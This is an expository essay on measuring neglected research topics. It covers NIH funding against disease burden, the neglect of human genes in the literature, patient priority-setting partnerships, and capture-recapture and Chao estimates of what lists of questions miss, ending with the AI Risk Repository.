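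| Study | Diseases | Year of funding | Variation explained by DALYs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gross and colleagues | 29 | 1996 | 39% |
| Gillum and colleagues | 29 | 2006 | 33% |
| Ballreich and colleagues | 46 | 2019 | 29% |
| Carter and Gevorkian | 26, without HIV | 1996 to 2019 | 5% to 23% |

The last row is lower mainly because Carter and Gevorkian used plain percentages, where one extreme disease can flatten the whole line. Gillum and colleagues and Ballreich and colleagues took logarithms, which shrink the distance between a $3 billion disease and a $300 million one. With HIV included, Carter and Gevorkian's five measures of burden explained on average 0.4% of the variation. They therefore left HIV out of their main results, but even then no measure explained more than about 5% in 2019. Both approaches are defensible. Any figure for the share that burden explains, such as "a third" or "almost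 nothing", should come with the scale and whether HIV is in the data.

More recent studies apply the same method within one branch of medicine. In *Incidence, mortality, and federal research funding by cancer type in the US* (2026), Mohindroo and Thomas, who both work at NIH or its cancer institute, compared cancers in the 2025 financial year and found that the most lethal receive disproportionately little federal support. For skin diseases, *Identifying Over- and Underfunded Diseases by Comparing National Institutes of Health Funding* (January 2026) reports a correlation of 0.32 between share of burden and share of funding (an R² of about 10%). Melanoma received nearly four times the share proportional to its burden.

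### Research and burden worldwide

No one has complete accounts of health research spending across the world, so global studies usually count articles. In *Attention to Local Health Burden and the Global Disparity of Health Research*, Evans, Shim and Ioannidis (2014) matched DALYs for 111 conditions with articles in MEDLINE, the main index of medical journals. They compared two explanations, that research follows a disease's global burden and that it follows the size of the market for treating it. They also examined how burden and wealth within countries relate to the global pattern, and concluded that the production of useful health knowledge is itself unequal.

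By 2020 it was already known that diseases of high-income countries attract much more research than diseases of poorer ones. In *Exploring why global health needs are unmet by research efforts*, Yegros-Yegros, van de Klippe and colleagues (2020) tested whether geography, the drug industry and the incentives to publish might account for this.

Schmallenbach, Bley and colleagues (2025), in *Global distribution of research efforts, disease burden*, tracked the mismatch between research and disease burden over time. They used a language model to match 5,032 medical subject terms to 180 causes of ill health, and so linked articles from 1999 to 2021 with 16 broad groups of disease. This gave 8.6 million links from 6.7 million articles, since an article can concern several diseases. For heart disease, where two cardiologists had sorted the terms by hand, the model classified 94.9% of articles correctly.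 The older method, which relies on the codes hospitals use for diagnoses, got 67.0% right, which is reason for some caution about earlier studies that used it.

They measured the mismatch with the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

D = Σ pₓ ln(pₓ / qₓ)

where pₓ is a disease's share of DALYs and qₓ its share of articles. Since qₓ / pₓ is the research-to-need ratio, D is the average of −ln R, with each disease weighted by its burden. It is zero when every ratio is 1. Take two diseases that each cause half of the burden, and suppose that 90% of articles concern the first and 10% the second. D is then 0.5 ln(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 ln(0.5/0.1), or 0.51. If the second disease declines until it causes only 30% of the burden, D falls to 0.15, although no researcher has changed subject.

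Much the same happened in the real data. The divergence halved between 1999 and 2019. It fell just as much when Schmallenbach and colleagues held the research shares at their 1999 values, but not at all when they held the burden shares constant instead. The improvement therefore came from changes in disease burden, not from research policy. Infectious diseases and other conditions concentrated in poorer regions had declined, which brought their share of the burden closer to the small share of research they already received. Over the same period, the mismatch for other diseases grew.

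The COVID-19 pandemic was an exception. Respiratory infections and tuberculosis rose from 3% of disease research in 2019 to between 12% and 14% in the next two years, as their share of the disease burden doubled to 16%. Schmallenbach and colleagues found that the mismatch was no different for articles with industry co-authors, but wider for late-stage trials sponsored by companies. They project that the divergence will rise by about half by 2050, and sooner if the United States stops funding research led from abroad. Both projections assume that past trends continue in a straight line, which the pandemic shows may not happen.

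### Need and opportunity

Johnson (1998), in *Disease Funding and NIH Priority Setting*, a briefing for the US Congress, reports NIH's position that scientific opportunity guides its decisions, while critics blamed politics. On NIH's view, a high ratio of spending to need may reflect good judgement, because money for a disease that is nearly curable can achieve more than the same money for a worse disease that nobody yet understands. Research on one disease can also help treat another. Carter and Gevorkian note that HIV research opened the way to similar treatments for hepatitis C.

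A simple model shows how far differences in tractability can justify unequal ratios of spending share to burden share. Suppose that each doubling of a disease's research budget removes the same fraction of its burden. The total gain from spending x on the disease is then t × b × ln x, where b is its burden and t measures how tractable it is, and the last pound spent yields t × b / x. The best division of the budget makes this yield equal for every disease, because otherwise moving a pound to a disease with a higher yield would help. Spending on each disease is then proportional to t × b, so it is proportional to burden only if all diseases are equally tractable. If two diseases have the same burden and the first is three times as tractable, the first should get 75% of the money. Their ratios would be 1.5 and 0.5, and moving both to 1 would reduce the total benefit to patients.

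*On the Unfairness of the 'Fair-share Principle' for Health Research* (Wang, 2026) adds objections that would hold even if every disease were equally tractable. In 2019 back and neck pain caused 3.37% of DALYs worldwide, and malaria and tuberculosis together caused 3.8%, so proportional funding would give them nearly equal budgets. But most people with back pain lose a little health, while many people with malaria die young, so someone who cares about the worst off would not treat the two alike. Proportional funding would also put 2% to 3% of health research money into road injuries, which better roads and lower speed limits may reduce more effectively than medical research. Research on quitting smoking would help patients with lung cancer, throat cancer and heart disease, so it is unclear which disease's budget should pay for it.

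Disease burden at home can also understate need. British spending on infectious disease grew in the years up to 2018, two years before the COVID-19 pandemic, even though infections then caused little ill health in the UK. According to the trade magazine European Pharmaceutical Review, the research included work against pandemics and drug-resistant infections, which threaten the whole world.

Ballreich and colleagues doubt that scientific opportunity explains how NIH allocates its funding. As science advances, breakthroughs should become more likely in some diseases and less likely in others, so funding that followed opportunity should shift too. They found that the distribution of funding across diseases in 2008, and even in 1996, largely predicted the distribution in 2019. This is good evidence that opportunity did not drive past spending. It does not show that spending in proportion to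 need would be better, or how a funder should choose between need and opportunity.

### What a study would be worth

Decision theory offers such a method, called value of information. It measures how much better people's choices would be if they had the answer to a research question. The result depends on need, meaning the number of people affected and how much they stand to gain or lose, and on opportunity, meaning the chance that a study would change what doctors do.

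The value of learning the truth is the expected payoff when people know it before choosing, minus the best expected payoff when they have to choose without it:

VOI = E[maxₐ U(a, θ)] − maxₐ E[U(a, θ)]

*a* is an option, θ is the unknown truth, U is the payoff and E is an average over the possible truths, weighted by their probabilities. The two terms differ only in whether the choice comes after or before the truth is known.

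Suppose a new treatment gains a patient 10 units of health with probability 0.6 and loses 8 units with probability 0.4, while standard care has a payoff of 0. Doctors who must choose now should use the treatment, because its expected payoff is 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 8 = 2.8. If they knew beforehand whether it would work, they would use it when it does and standard care when it doesn't, for an expected payoff of 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6. The value of information is therefore 6 − 2.8 = 3.2 per patient, which equals the expected harm they would avoid, 0.4 × 8.

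Real studies are imperfect, so they are worth less. Suppose a trial gives the right result 80% of the time, whether the treatment is good or bad. Doctors would use the treatment after a favourable result and stay with standard care after an unfavourable one. The expected payoff is then 0.6 × 0.8 × 10 − 0.4 × 0.2 × 8 = 4.16, and the trial is worth 4.16 − 2.8 = 1.36 per patient.

A study is valuable only if its result could change a decision. If the treatment gained either 10 units or 2, doctors should use it in both cases, so learning which was true would change nothing. There can be little reason to run a particular trial even when the disease has a huge burden and many open questions. Suppose the trial in the example would guide the care of 5,000 patients, for a total value of 6,800 units. Another trial, for a disease with 100,000 patients, might be so unlikely to change their treatment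 that it is worth 0.02 units per patient, or 2,000 in total. If the two trials cost the same, a funder that ranked them by disease burden would probably choose the less valuable one.

Value of information answers the objection about opportunity, at least for trials that compare treatments. It needs more judgement than a burden table, because someone has to estimate the probability of success, here 0.6, from earlier trials or experts' opinions. If the true probability is 0.9, perfect information is worth only 0.8 per patient. Basic research is harder still to value this way, because it may lead to treatments that no one can yet include among the options.

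### Questions outside the calculation

Burden tables list diseases, and a disease is far broader than a question. If the health agency in the earlier example gave lung disease exactly its share of funding, the ratio would be 1 even if all that money went to three questions about one drug. The ratio would not show that damp housing had received nothing. Viergever (2013), in *The mismatch between the health research and development (R&D) that is needed*, made a similar complaint about health research worldwide. Epidemiologists had made good progress in measuring the burden of disease, but they and others assessed the need for new knowledge only occasionally, for selected diseases.

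The rows come from the Global Burden of Disease Study, a long-running project that estimates the harm from 375 causes. Wang explains that it assigns each death to a single cause. When someone with HIV dies of tuberculosis, the death counts towards HIV and adds nothing to the case for better tuberculosis drugs. Smoking and poor schooling are not on the list of causes, because the study records what happens in or close to the body. Rare diseases often have no row of their own, and Huntington's disease falls under "other neurological disorders". Schmallenbach and colleagues left out such mixed groups because they are hard to match with research, so their comparison could not have shown whether scientists neglect Huntington's. *Tracking funding disparities in global health aid with machine learning* (2026), a study of foreign aid, acknowledges the same weakness, that a fixed set of causes may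 be slow to respond to new priorities outside it.

Researchers can add a condition that a comparison of spending with need has left out. *Long COVID disability burden in US adults* (Bonuck et al., 2026) did this for long COVID, the lasting illness that some people have after a coronavirus infection. It used Census Bureau surveys to estimate how common the illness was, and calculated that its burden of disability was close to that of Alzheimer's or asthma. Long COVID had received 14% of the NIH funding that would match that burden. The result is useful to a funder, but long COVID was already a known condition with many patients, and the calculation only estimated its burden. Outside health, even the size of a problem is hard to measure, and researchers who study AI governance have had to compare policy documents with experts' ratings of vulnerability.

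Value of information has the same limit, and the treatment example shows how large it can be. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the drug also damages memory after many years, at a cost of 12 units per patient. Including this possibility in the model lowers the drug's expected payoff to 2.8 − 0.2 × 12 = 0.4, so doctors would still narrowly prefer it. If a study could settle the memory question first, they would use the drug only if it was safe for memory, and their expected payoff would be 0.8 × 2.8 = 2.24. The study is therefore worth 2.24 − 0.4 = 1.84 per patient, more than the imperfect trial of the drug's main effect.

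If nobody thinks of memory, the model still gives 2.8 for the drug and 3.2 for perfect information about its main effect. It doesn't score a study of memory at all. An analyst could add a general allowance for unknown harms, which might make doctors more cautious about the drug but wouldn't identify memory as something to test.

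## Neglected topics where a complete list exists: the case of human genes

Burden tables and value-of-information models cover only what their makers thought to include, but the list of human genes came from sequencing the human genome, which revealed thousands of genes that nobody had been looking for. A gene is a stretch of DNA, and the best-known genes carry the instructions for making proteins. Dunham (2018), in *Human genes*, describes the result of the sequencing as a "parts list" of around 20,000 protein-coding genes. The number of genes that don't code for proteins is less certain (the best estimate at the time was just under 16,000), so studies of neglect mostly keep to the protein-coding ones.

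With this list, an auditor can count the papers on each gene. In *Large-scale investigation of the reasons why potentially important genes are ignored*, Stoeger, Gerlach and colleagues (2018) found that 5% of protein-coding genes account for half of the publications. When they divided each paper equally among the genes it covered, 27% of genes had received less than one full paper in total. Dunham compares this concentration to looking for lost keys under a street lamp because the light is better there.

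### Ignored genes in the brain

A gene with no papers might not matter, so auditors also need a sign of importance from outside the literature. Otherwise, well-studied genes would look important just for being well studied. In *Functionally Enigmatic Genes*, Pandey, Lu and colleagues (2014) rejected the number of other proteins that a protein interacts with as a sign of importance. Researchers often report specific interactions in papers, so a protein with many known partners will also have many papers.

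They instead used expression, the amount of RNA that cells copy from a gene, which laboratories can measure for nearly all genes at once. They compared mouse brains with more than 20 other organs and tissues and kept the genes that were at least eight times as active in the brain. This left about 650 genes, nearly all with a clear human counterpart. The test misses some important genes, such as BDNF, which plays a well-known role in brain development but is also active in the kidneys and eyes.

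To count the papers, Pandey and colleagues paired ambiguous names with a second keyword, because an abbreviation like "NSE" can stand for a brain enzyme or for "normal squamous epithelia", a type of tissue. They limited the search to neuroscience and excluded some 850 papers that list hundreds of genes but contain little information about any of them.

The top 5% of the genes accounted for about 68% of the neuroscience papers, and the bottom half for 1%. There were 106 ignored genes, meaning genes with at most one paper. With a limit of five papers, there would be about 200.

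Pandey and colleagues then looked for differences between the ignored genes and the well-studied ones. Both kinds were equally well connected in networks of genes that become active together, and they had similar numbers of related genes. The 100 best-studied genes averaged 4.7 known protein domains (the working parts of a protein), against 2.0 for the 100 least studied, but across all 650 genes the number of domains accounted for only about 4% of the variation in the number of papers. The biggest difference was the date of discovery, with a median year of 1988 for the well-studied genes and 2002 for the ignored ones. They concluded that researchers mostly keep working on the genes that were discovered first.

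They also found that the growth of neuroscience was not solving the problem. In the 1990s about 25 of these genes received their first neuroscience paper each year, but by 2012 only about six did, although neuroscientists were publishing far more papers.

### Predicting how much attention a gene gets

The date of discovery doesn't explain why biologists found some genes earlier than others, so Stoeger and colleagues looked for an explanation in the genes themselves. They used 36 sources to build a database of 430 features of each gene, such as its length, the electric charge of its protein and the number of tissues in which it is active. They computed these features from the gene's sequence or took them from genome-wide experiments. They then trained a model on 90% of the genes to predict how many papers each one had, tested it on the other 10%, and repeated this at least 400 times with different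 random splits.

They measured accuracy with Spearman's rank correlation, which compares the predicted order of the genes with the real one. If no two genes tie,

ρ = 1 − 6Σdᵢ² / (n(n² − 1))

where n is the number of genes and dᵢ is the difference between gene *i*'s predicted and actual rank. A perfect prediction gives 1 and random guesses give about 0. If a model ranks five genes correctly except that it swaps the first with the second and the fourth with the fifth, Σdᵢ² is 4 and ρ is 1 − 24/120, or 0.8.

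| What the model knew about each gene | ρ |
|---|---|
| All 430 features | 0.64 |
| The 15 most useful features | 0.61 |
| All features, and the year of the first paper on the human gene | 0.75 |
| All features, and the years of the first papers on its counterparts in other species | 0.81 |
| All features, and the number of papers on those counterparts | 0.87 |

The first row is the most striking, because the model used no information about disease, funding or the history of research. Its 15 most useful features include how much RNA and protein a gene produces, how long the gene is and how sensitive it is to mutation. Scientists had already suspected that all 15 make a gene easier or harder to study with traditional methods. Similar features also helped to predict when the first paper on a gene appeared, which suggests that biologists discovered the easier genes first and then kept studying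 them. The last row is weaker evidence about causes, since interest in a human gene also leads people to study its counterpart in mice.

The predictions don't prove that biologists chose badly, because a gene that is sensitive to mutation may be both easier to study and more important. Stoeger and colleagues therefore checked two other signs of importance. The first was that people rarely carry broken copies of the gene, which suggests that losing it does harm. The second was that the gene had turned up in genome-wide association studies, which compare many people's DNA to find variants linked to a disease or trait. The most-studied genes were three to five times as likely as the least-studied to show these signs, but they received 13 times the attention. If these signs are a fair measure of need, the most-studied genes get roughly three to four times as much research relative to need as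 the least-studied.

The features, combined with the dates of early work on other species, also predicted how much NIH spent on each gene, with a ρ of 0.70. On their own, known links between genes and diseases gave a ρ of only 0.43.

The model probably understates how little we know about the most obscure genes, because it covers only the 12,948 genes with complete data. A third of named genes lacked at least one feature, and those genes tended to have fewer papers.

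Stoeger and colleagues argue that the old obstacles matter less now. For 83% of the unstudied genes, databases already hold information that could help plan an experiment. But if the trend continued, it would take at least five decades to study every gene adequately. Young scientists also have a reason to avoid the least-studied genes, since those who had published on the least-studied fifth were less likely to later lead a research group.

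### Where a gene drops out

Many modern experiments test nearly all genes at once, so an obscure gene can appear in the results even if nobody was interested in it. Richardson, Tejedor Navarro and colleagues (2024), in *Understudied genes are lost in a leaky pipeline*, considered three reasons such genes might remain obscure: the experiments rarely pick them out, the experimenters find them but don't pursue them, or later researchers don't follow them up.

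Richardson and colleagues collected studies that used four methods: transcriptomics, which measures which genes become more or less active, for example in diseased tissue; CRISPR screens, which disable genes one at a time to see what changes; affinity purification, which finds proteins that bind to each other; and genome-wide association studies. Public databases record all the genes that these studies found, known as "hits". They compared the hits with the genes named in each paper's title and abstract, and then with the hits named in the titles and abstracts of papers that cited it.

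| Method | Studies | Genes found | Named in the studies' titles and abstracts | Named in citing papers' titles and abstracts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transcriptomics | 148 | 18,295 | 161 (0.9%) | 692 |
| CRISPR screens | 15 | 9,268 | 18 (0.2%) | 19 |
| Affinity purification | 296 | 7,919 | 311 (3.9%) | 407 |
| Genome-wide association | 450 | 1,043 | 413 (39.6%) | 319 |

The experiments pick out obscure genes. The transcriptomic studies found most protein-coding genes, and as a group these had received about as much attention as other genes.

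The small number of named genes isn't alarming in itself, because an abstract has room for only a few and 161 is about one per study. But with all four methods, scientists favoured genes that were already well studied. This held when Richardson and colleagues picked one gene at random from each abstract. Except for the CRISPR screens, it also held when they measured a gene's popularity by papers published before 2003. All the studies came later, so they can't have made the genes popular.

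Genome-wide association studies differ somewhat from the rest because much of their skew toward well-studied genes was present before anyone wrote a paper. The typical gene they found was already better studied than 75% of all genes, and the typical gene named in their abstracts was better studied than 85%.

Later researchers mostly repeated the original choice of genes or corrected it slightly. The 692 genes in papers citing the transcriptomic studies were about as well studied as the original 161. Most of the loss of obscure genes therefore happens between the results and the write-up, but Richardson and colleagues can't tell exactly when. The experimenters may have dropped these genes when choosing what to test further, or only when summarising their findings. Some of the genes may also appear in the main text, which the comparison did not include.

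An audit based on abstracts would therefore miss much of what the experiments found. It would find only 161 genes across the 148 transcriptomic studies, while the databases hold evidence on more than 18,000. In this case, auditors could easily find neglected topics by reading the deposited data.

To find out why scientists prefer some hits, Richardson and colleagues collected 45 factors that earlier papers had proposed and for which data existed. For at least one of the four methods, 33 of these factors were associated with which genes the scientists named. The best yes-or-no predictor was whether a public catalogue offered a plasmid (a ring of DNA used in experiments) for the gene. The best numerical predictor was the number of existing papers on the gene. In transcriptomic studies, a gene was also about four times as likely to be named if chemists knew of a compound that affects it.

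Many of the 33 factors rise and fall together, so they are not 33 separate reasons. Some are probably results of past attention, since laboratories make plasmids for the genes they already study. The method also couldn't test explanations for which there was no data, such as experts' tendency to deepen their existing expertise.

Fear of being ignored doesn't seem to be a good reason to avoid less-studied genes. Since 2001, papers on these genes have tended to receive more citations than papers on popular ones. For genome-wide studies, the popularity of the genes named made no significant difference to citations.

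Old research habits quickly shaped the study of COVID-19. Stoeger and Amaral (2020), in *COVID-19 research risks ignoring important host genes due to pre-established research patterns*, examined 10,395 papers on the disease that mentioned human genes. Four genome-wide datasets had already linked certain genes to infection, but the papers had not yet mentioned 56% to 71% of them, depending on the dataset. The first 100 genes to appear in the papers were 29% more likely to be in one of the datasets than the other genes mentioned, yet they appeared about 31 times as often. However, only 48 genes were in two of the datasets and none were in three, so some of the ignored genes may have had little to do with the disease. The field was also less than a year old.

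### Whether the neglect is a mistake

In a published comment, *Far away from the lamppost*, Oprea, Jan and colleagues (2018) agreed that research was badly skewed but thought Stoeger and colleagues had overlooked work on neglected genes that was already being funded. NIH had started a programme in 2014 on little-known proteins that drugs might be able to target. An international consortium was breeding a strain of mice for each gene, with that gene disabled, and had already investigated 47% of the 500 promising but understudied genes that Stoeger and colleagues had listed. Oprea and colleagues added that some programmes were producing data and materials faster than researchers could learn about them.

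In their *Reply to "Far away from the lamppost"* (2018), Stoeger, Gerlach and colleagues welcomed these programmes but doubted that they were enough. About 18,000 genes were neither on the list of 500 nor eligible for the NIH programme. A recent NIH call would fund at most seven projects, each with up to $100,000 for one year, and researchers would have to start almost from scratch. NIH's exploratory research grants had also favoured the same genes as its ordinary grants.

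Later evidence gives some support to the reply. *A longitudinal analysis of function annotations of the human proteome* (Phan, Joshi and colleagues, 2025) measured how unequally knowledge is spread across human proteins, using a database of protein functions and a statistic that economists use for income inequality. This inequality stayed high from 2013 to 2022. The programmes cover only part of the genome and may need longer, but by 2022 they had not visibly changed the overall pattern.

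The argument matters only if the neglected genes do something important. Rocha, Jayaram and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Functional unknomics*. They scored genes by how much a standard database records about their function, and chose low-scoring ones that humans share with fruit flies. They then reduced each gene's activity throughout the fly's body. At first, 162 of 358 genes seemed necessary for survival, but some of the fly strains had a defect that could itself kill the flies. After the team removed those strains, 62 of the remaining 260 genes (24%) still affected survival. Further tests on the others revealed genes involved in fertility, movement and resistance to stress.

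So neglected genes can be essential, even in an animal that geneticists have studied for decades. But Rocha and colleagues chose genes that evolution has preserved across many animals. Such genes are likely to matter more than average, so the 24% can't be applied to neglected genes in general.

The more recent *Evolutionary and functional constraints structure human gene research visibility* (Eswaran, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) suggests that much of the neglected genome differs from the well-studied part. It compared the 500 most-studied genes with a random sample from the less-studied half. To estimate how strongly natural selection has conserved each gene, it compared humans with macaques using dN/dS, the rate of mutations that change the protein divided by the rate of mutations that don't. If a protein matters, natural selection removes most changes to it and the ratio falls well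 below 1. The median was 0.077 for the most-studied genes and 0.131 for the less-studied ones. The less-studied genes were also only about a quarter as active on average, were active in fewer tissues and included more that had arisen recently in evolution.

This seems to contradict Pandey and colleagues, who found few biological differences. But they had selected genes that were highly active in the brain, and over 98% of these also existed in at least five species. This excluded most of the weakly active and recently evolved genes that Eswaran and colleagues found to be neglected. History seems to matter most among genes that are similar in these respects, but biology also matters across the whole genome.

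Eswaran and colleagues conclude that scientists neglect genes out of both habit and practical difficulty. Their results don't show that the neglected genes are unimportant, since even the less-studied group had a ratio far below 1. They also left out genes with fewer than ten papers, so the comparison omits the most obscure ones. How funders should respond depends on the balance between the two causes. If scientists avoid certain genes because those genes are hard to study, better tools such as the mouse strains should help. If they avoid them out of habit, or to protect their careers, funders will also have to pay people to change subject.

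### What the method needs

Gene studies can measure neglect because they have two things that most fields lack. The first is a complete list of topics that doesn't depend on researchers' interests. In their reply, Stoeger and colleagues suggest that biology may be the only science in which researchers can measure their ignorance this way. Only a few parts of alignment research have a comparable list, such as a list of a trained model's components. The second is a measure of importance that doesn't depend on how much researchers have studied a topic, such as how active a gene is or how much an animal is harmed by losing it. Many measures that seem independent of researchers' attention are affected by it. Eswaran and colleagues warn that scientists are more likely to discover a gene's links to disease if they already study that gene, so even carefully checked databases can make popular genes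 seem more important.

Even a complete list of genes leaves out the questions that could be asked about each one. When Dunham worked on the C4 genes as a student, they were already well studied, and their role in the immune system seemed settled. Nearly 30 years later, another team showed that variation in C4 affects the risk of schizophrenia. A count of papers would have marked C4 as well covered throughout those years, although nobody had asked about its role in schizophrenia.

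A finer list could include every combination of a gene and a disease. With 20,000 genes and the 602 disease terms that Richardson and colleagues used in one analysis, that makes about 12 million questions. The list would include C4 and schizophrenia but, as with the cells of an evidence gap map, someone would still have to pick out the few questions that matter. Pairs of genes that might work together would add about 200 million more.

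The list can still lead people to questions that are not on it. Richardson and colleagues built a tool that shows scientists which of their hits are understudied, and used an early version to look for neglected genes in research on ageing. The tool drew their attention to *Sfpq*, a gene that becomes less active as mice age. Other scientists had shown that cells need *Sfpq* to copy long genes, so the team wondered whether long genes in general become less active with age, and found that they do in several species. It took biologists who knew the earlier work on *Sfpq* to think of that question. The account of the tool's role comes from the people who built it. Two other groups published similar findings within about three months, so the question would probably have come up without the tool.

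## Estimating how much a list of questions leaves out

Most fields, unlike genetics, have no ready-made list of questions, so researchers, officials or funders usually write one. Asking people outside the field is one way to check such a list, and comparing it with independently written lists is another.

### Asking people outside the field

The James Lind Alliance, a British initiative that began in 2004, runs priority-setting partnerships in which patients, carers and clinicians agree which unanswered questions about a condition matter most. Deane and colleagues (2014) describe one in *Priority setting partnership to identify the top 10 research priorities for the management of Parkinson's disease*.

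A steering group of patients, carers and clinicians sets the scope, then runs an open survey asking anyone with experience of the condition what they would like research to answer. In the Parkinson's partnership, 1,000 people, 60% of them patients, sent in 4,100 responses. The partnership excluded employees of drug and device companies and researchers without a clinical role.

To turn the responses into a list, the team next drops those outside the scope, merges those that ask the same thing, rewrites the rest as research questions, and removes any that existing studies answer. In the Parkinson's partnership, this left 94 questions. In a second survey, 475 people chose their ten most important. A workshop of 27 people then discussed the 26 most popular questions and agreed on a top 10, which included balance and falls, sleep problems and stress.

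The 94 questions are more useful than the top 10 for finding unlisted gaps. The later rounds favour problems that many people share, so a question from one observant patient can easily drop out.

Patients can point out what is missing from researchers' lists, as they did for rheumatoid arthritis. Trials of treatments for the disease used to measure pain, swollen joints and physical function, but seldom fatigue. In 2002 the international group that recommends what these trials should measure invited patients to its conference, where they told the researchers how much fatigue affected them. Kirwan and colleagues reported in 2007 that the group now recommended measuring it.

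*Relation between agendas of the research community and the research consumer* (Tallon, Chard and Dieppe, 2000) compared research on treatments for osteoarthritis of the knee with the research patients wanted. Drugs accounted for 59% of the research and surgery for 26%, which left 15% for everything else. When 99 patients ranked topics for research, 36 put knee replacement first and 21 put education and advice first. Education and advice therefore had at most 15% of the research but 21% of the first choices. If first choices are a fair measure of need, the research-to-need ratio for education and advice was 0.7 or less.

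*Patients', clinicians' and the research communities' priorities for treatment research* (Crowe et al., 2015) made a broader comparison using 14 of the alliance's partnerships. Drugs made up 18% of the treatments mentioned in the partnerships' priorities, 37% of those in registered trials without commercial sponsors, and 86% of those in commercial trials. Part of the difference may come from the method, because partnerships remove questions that studies have already answered. If drugs have had the most trials, more questions about drugs will have been removed. But that is unlikely to explain the whole gap between 18% and 86%, and companies have an obvious reason to test what they can sell.

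There is less evidence on whether funders act on the priorities. Staley and colleagues (2020) interviewed people involved in partnerships for *What happens after James Lind Alliance Priority Setting Partnerships?* and found that publishing a top 10 was seldom enough. Someone usually had to turn broad priorities into specific research questions and persuade funders to support them. Even when a matching study follows, the partnership may not have caused it. For example, a publicly funded British trial is testing whether rivastigmine prevents falls in people with Parkinson's, which matches one of the Parkinson's partnership's top 10 priorities, but a smaller trial of the same drug had recruited its patients before the partnership published its list.

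A partnership can find questions that researchers left out, but only if a participant already has the question, or at least the problem, in mind. It also doesn't indicate how many questions the participants themselves missed.

### What the overlap between two lists reveals

Suppose two groups independently write lists of the open questions on a subject. The first list has 40 questions, the second has 30, and 20 are on both. Together the groups have found 40 + 30 − 20 = 50 questions.

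The first group found 20 of the second group's 30 questions, or two-thirds. If those 30 are a fair sample of all the questions there are, the first group also found about two-thirds of the whole. Its 40 questions would then be two-thirds of the total, which must be 60:

N = n₁ × n₂ / m = 40 × 30 / 20 = 60

where n₁ and n₂ are the lengths of the lists and m is the number of questions they share. About ten questions are therefore on neither list. Ecologists call this method capture-recapture, because they use it to count animals. They catch some fish, mark them, put them back and see how many of the next catch have marks.

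The estimate is rough when lists are this short. The usual formula for its margin of error gives a range of about 50 to 70 questions, so the two groups might have missed anywhere from none to about 20.

The analyst also has to decide when two entries are the same question, which is harder than checking whether a fish has a mark. One group might write "Does damp housing cause the disease?" and the other "What role does mould play?" If the analyst treats four such pairs as different questions, the overlap falls from 20 to 16 and the estimate rises to 75. Looser matching increases the overlap and lowers the estimate.

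### Good-Turing and Chao estimates

With more than two lists, an analyst can estimate how much is missing by counting the questions that appear on only one list. Many such questions suggest that others are still missing. If nearly every question appears on several lists, the lists probably include most of what their authors could find.

Alan Turing and his colleague I. J. Good developed the first of these estimates during the Second World War, while working on German codes, and Good published it in 1953. If a collection has n entries, of which f₁ are questions that appear only once, the chance that the next entry will be new is about

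f₁ / n

We can see why by treating each entry in turn as the last to arrive. It would be new only if its question appears nowhere else in the collection, which is true of f₁ of the n entries. The next entry should behave much like the others, so its chance of raising a new question is about f₁/n. If a survey collects 5,000 responses and 50 raise a question that nobody else raised, about 1% of further responses should raise a new question.

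A low figure means that collecting more responses from similar people would be a poor use of time. It doesn't give the number of missing questions, because the 1% could be a few fairly common questions or hundreds of rare ones.

The statistician Anne Chao found a way to estimate a minimum for that number in the 1980s. Her method also uses f₂, the number of questions that appear on exactly two lists. Suppose there are k lists, and that question *i* has a chance pᵢ of appearing on any one of them. On average, the numbers of questions that appear on no list, on one list and on two lists are

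f₀ = Σ (1 − pᵢ)ᵏ

f₁ = Σ k pᵢ (1 − pᵢ)ᵏ⁻¹

f₂ = Σ ½ k(k − 1) pᵢ² (1 − pᵢ)ᵏ⁻²

The analyst can count f₁ and f₂ but not f₀. A standard result in algebra, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, links the three: the square of Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)ᵏ⁻¹ can't exceed Σ (1 − pᵢ)ᵏ multiplied by Σ pᵢ²(1 − pᵢ)ᵏ⁻². Replacing each sum with its f and rearranging gives

f₀ ≥ ((k − 1) / k) × f₁² / (2 f₂)

Adding this to the number of questions seen gives the Chao estimate of the total. In the example with two lists, 30 questions appear once and 20 appear twice, so the formula gives ½ × 900 / 40, or about 11 missing questions, close to the earlier estimate of ten.

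The two sides are equal only when every question has the same chance of appearing on a list. If some questions are easier to think of than others, the true number of missing questions is higher on average than the formula gives. A Chao estimate therefore means "probably at least this many", though it can be too high by chance, especially when f₂ is small.

### Checking whether a search found every study

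Reviewers can use the same arithmetic to check a systematic review, with studies in place of questions and databases in place of lists. Spoor and colleagues proposed this in the *British Medical Journal* in 1996. If a search of one database finds 80 eligible trials, a search of another finds 60, and 48 are in both, the estimated total is 80 × 60 / 48 = 100. Together the searches found 92 different trials, so the reviewers should expect that they missed about eight.

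In *The capture–mark–recapture technique can be used as a stopping rule when searching in systematic reviews* (2009), Kastner and colleagues applied the method to a review of tools for managing osteoporosis. Under this rule, reviewers keep searching until the estimated number of missing articles is small enough to ignore.

But databases are rarely independent. Two that cover the same major journals overlap more than independent ones would, which makes the search look more complete than it is. A trial that a company never published is in neither database, so it cannot affect the estimate.

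A different check uses studies that the reviewers already know. Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2024) used it in *The AI Risk Repository*, when they searched for published classifications of the risks from AI. Machine-learning software ranked the records by likely relevance, and they read from the top. One of their conditions for stopping was that they had found all four key papers they had picked in advance. When they had met every other condition, one of the four was still several thousand records down the queue. They switched to another model, which put the missing paper among its first two records. Four papers are too few to estimate the share of relevant papers a search misses, but the check revealed a fault that the other stopping rules did not.

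The search also missed eligible documents for reasons unrelated to that fault. The April 2024 search led to a first release with 43 documents. Later updates added at least seven that had appeared by the end of 2023, including a 2018 review of research on the safety of highly capable AI. The first release therefore had at most 86% of the eligible documents (43 of 50).

### Counting the risks of AI

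The AI Risk Repository is a good test of these estimates because it records what many independent lists contain. Slattery, who works at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, told the university's computer science and AI laboratory that he worried decision-makers who consult incomplete lists could "develop collective blind spots". The March 2026 version of the repository has 1,725 risks from 74 documents. Slattery and his colleagues extracted every risk from each document and sorted the risks into 24 broad categories, which they call subdomains, such as fraud, environmental harm and AI systems that pursue goals in conflict with those of people.

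The median document covers eight of the 24 subdomains, and the fullest covers 20. Two documents cover only one, and two others list no risks that fit the scheme. Unfair discrimination appears in 63% of the documents, competition between AI developers in 21%, risks from interacting AI systems in 7%, and the welfare of AI systems in 3%.

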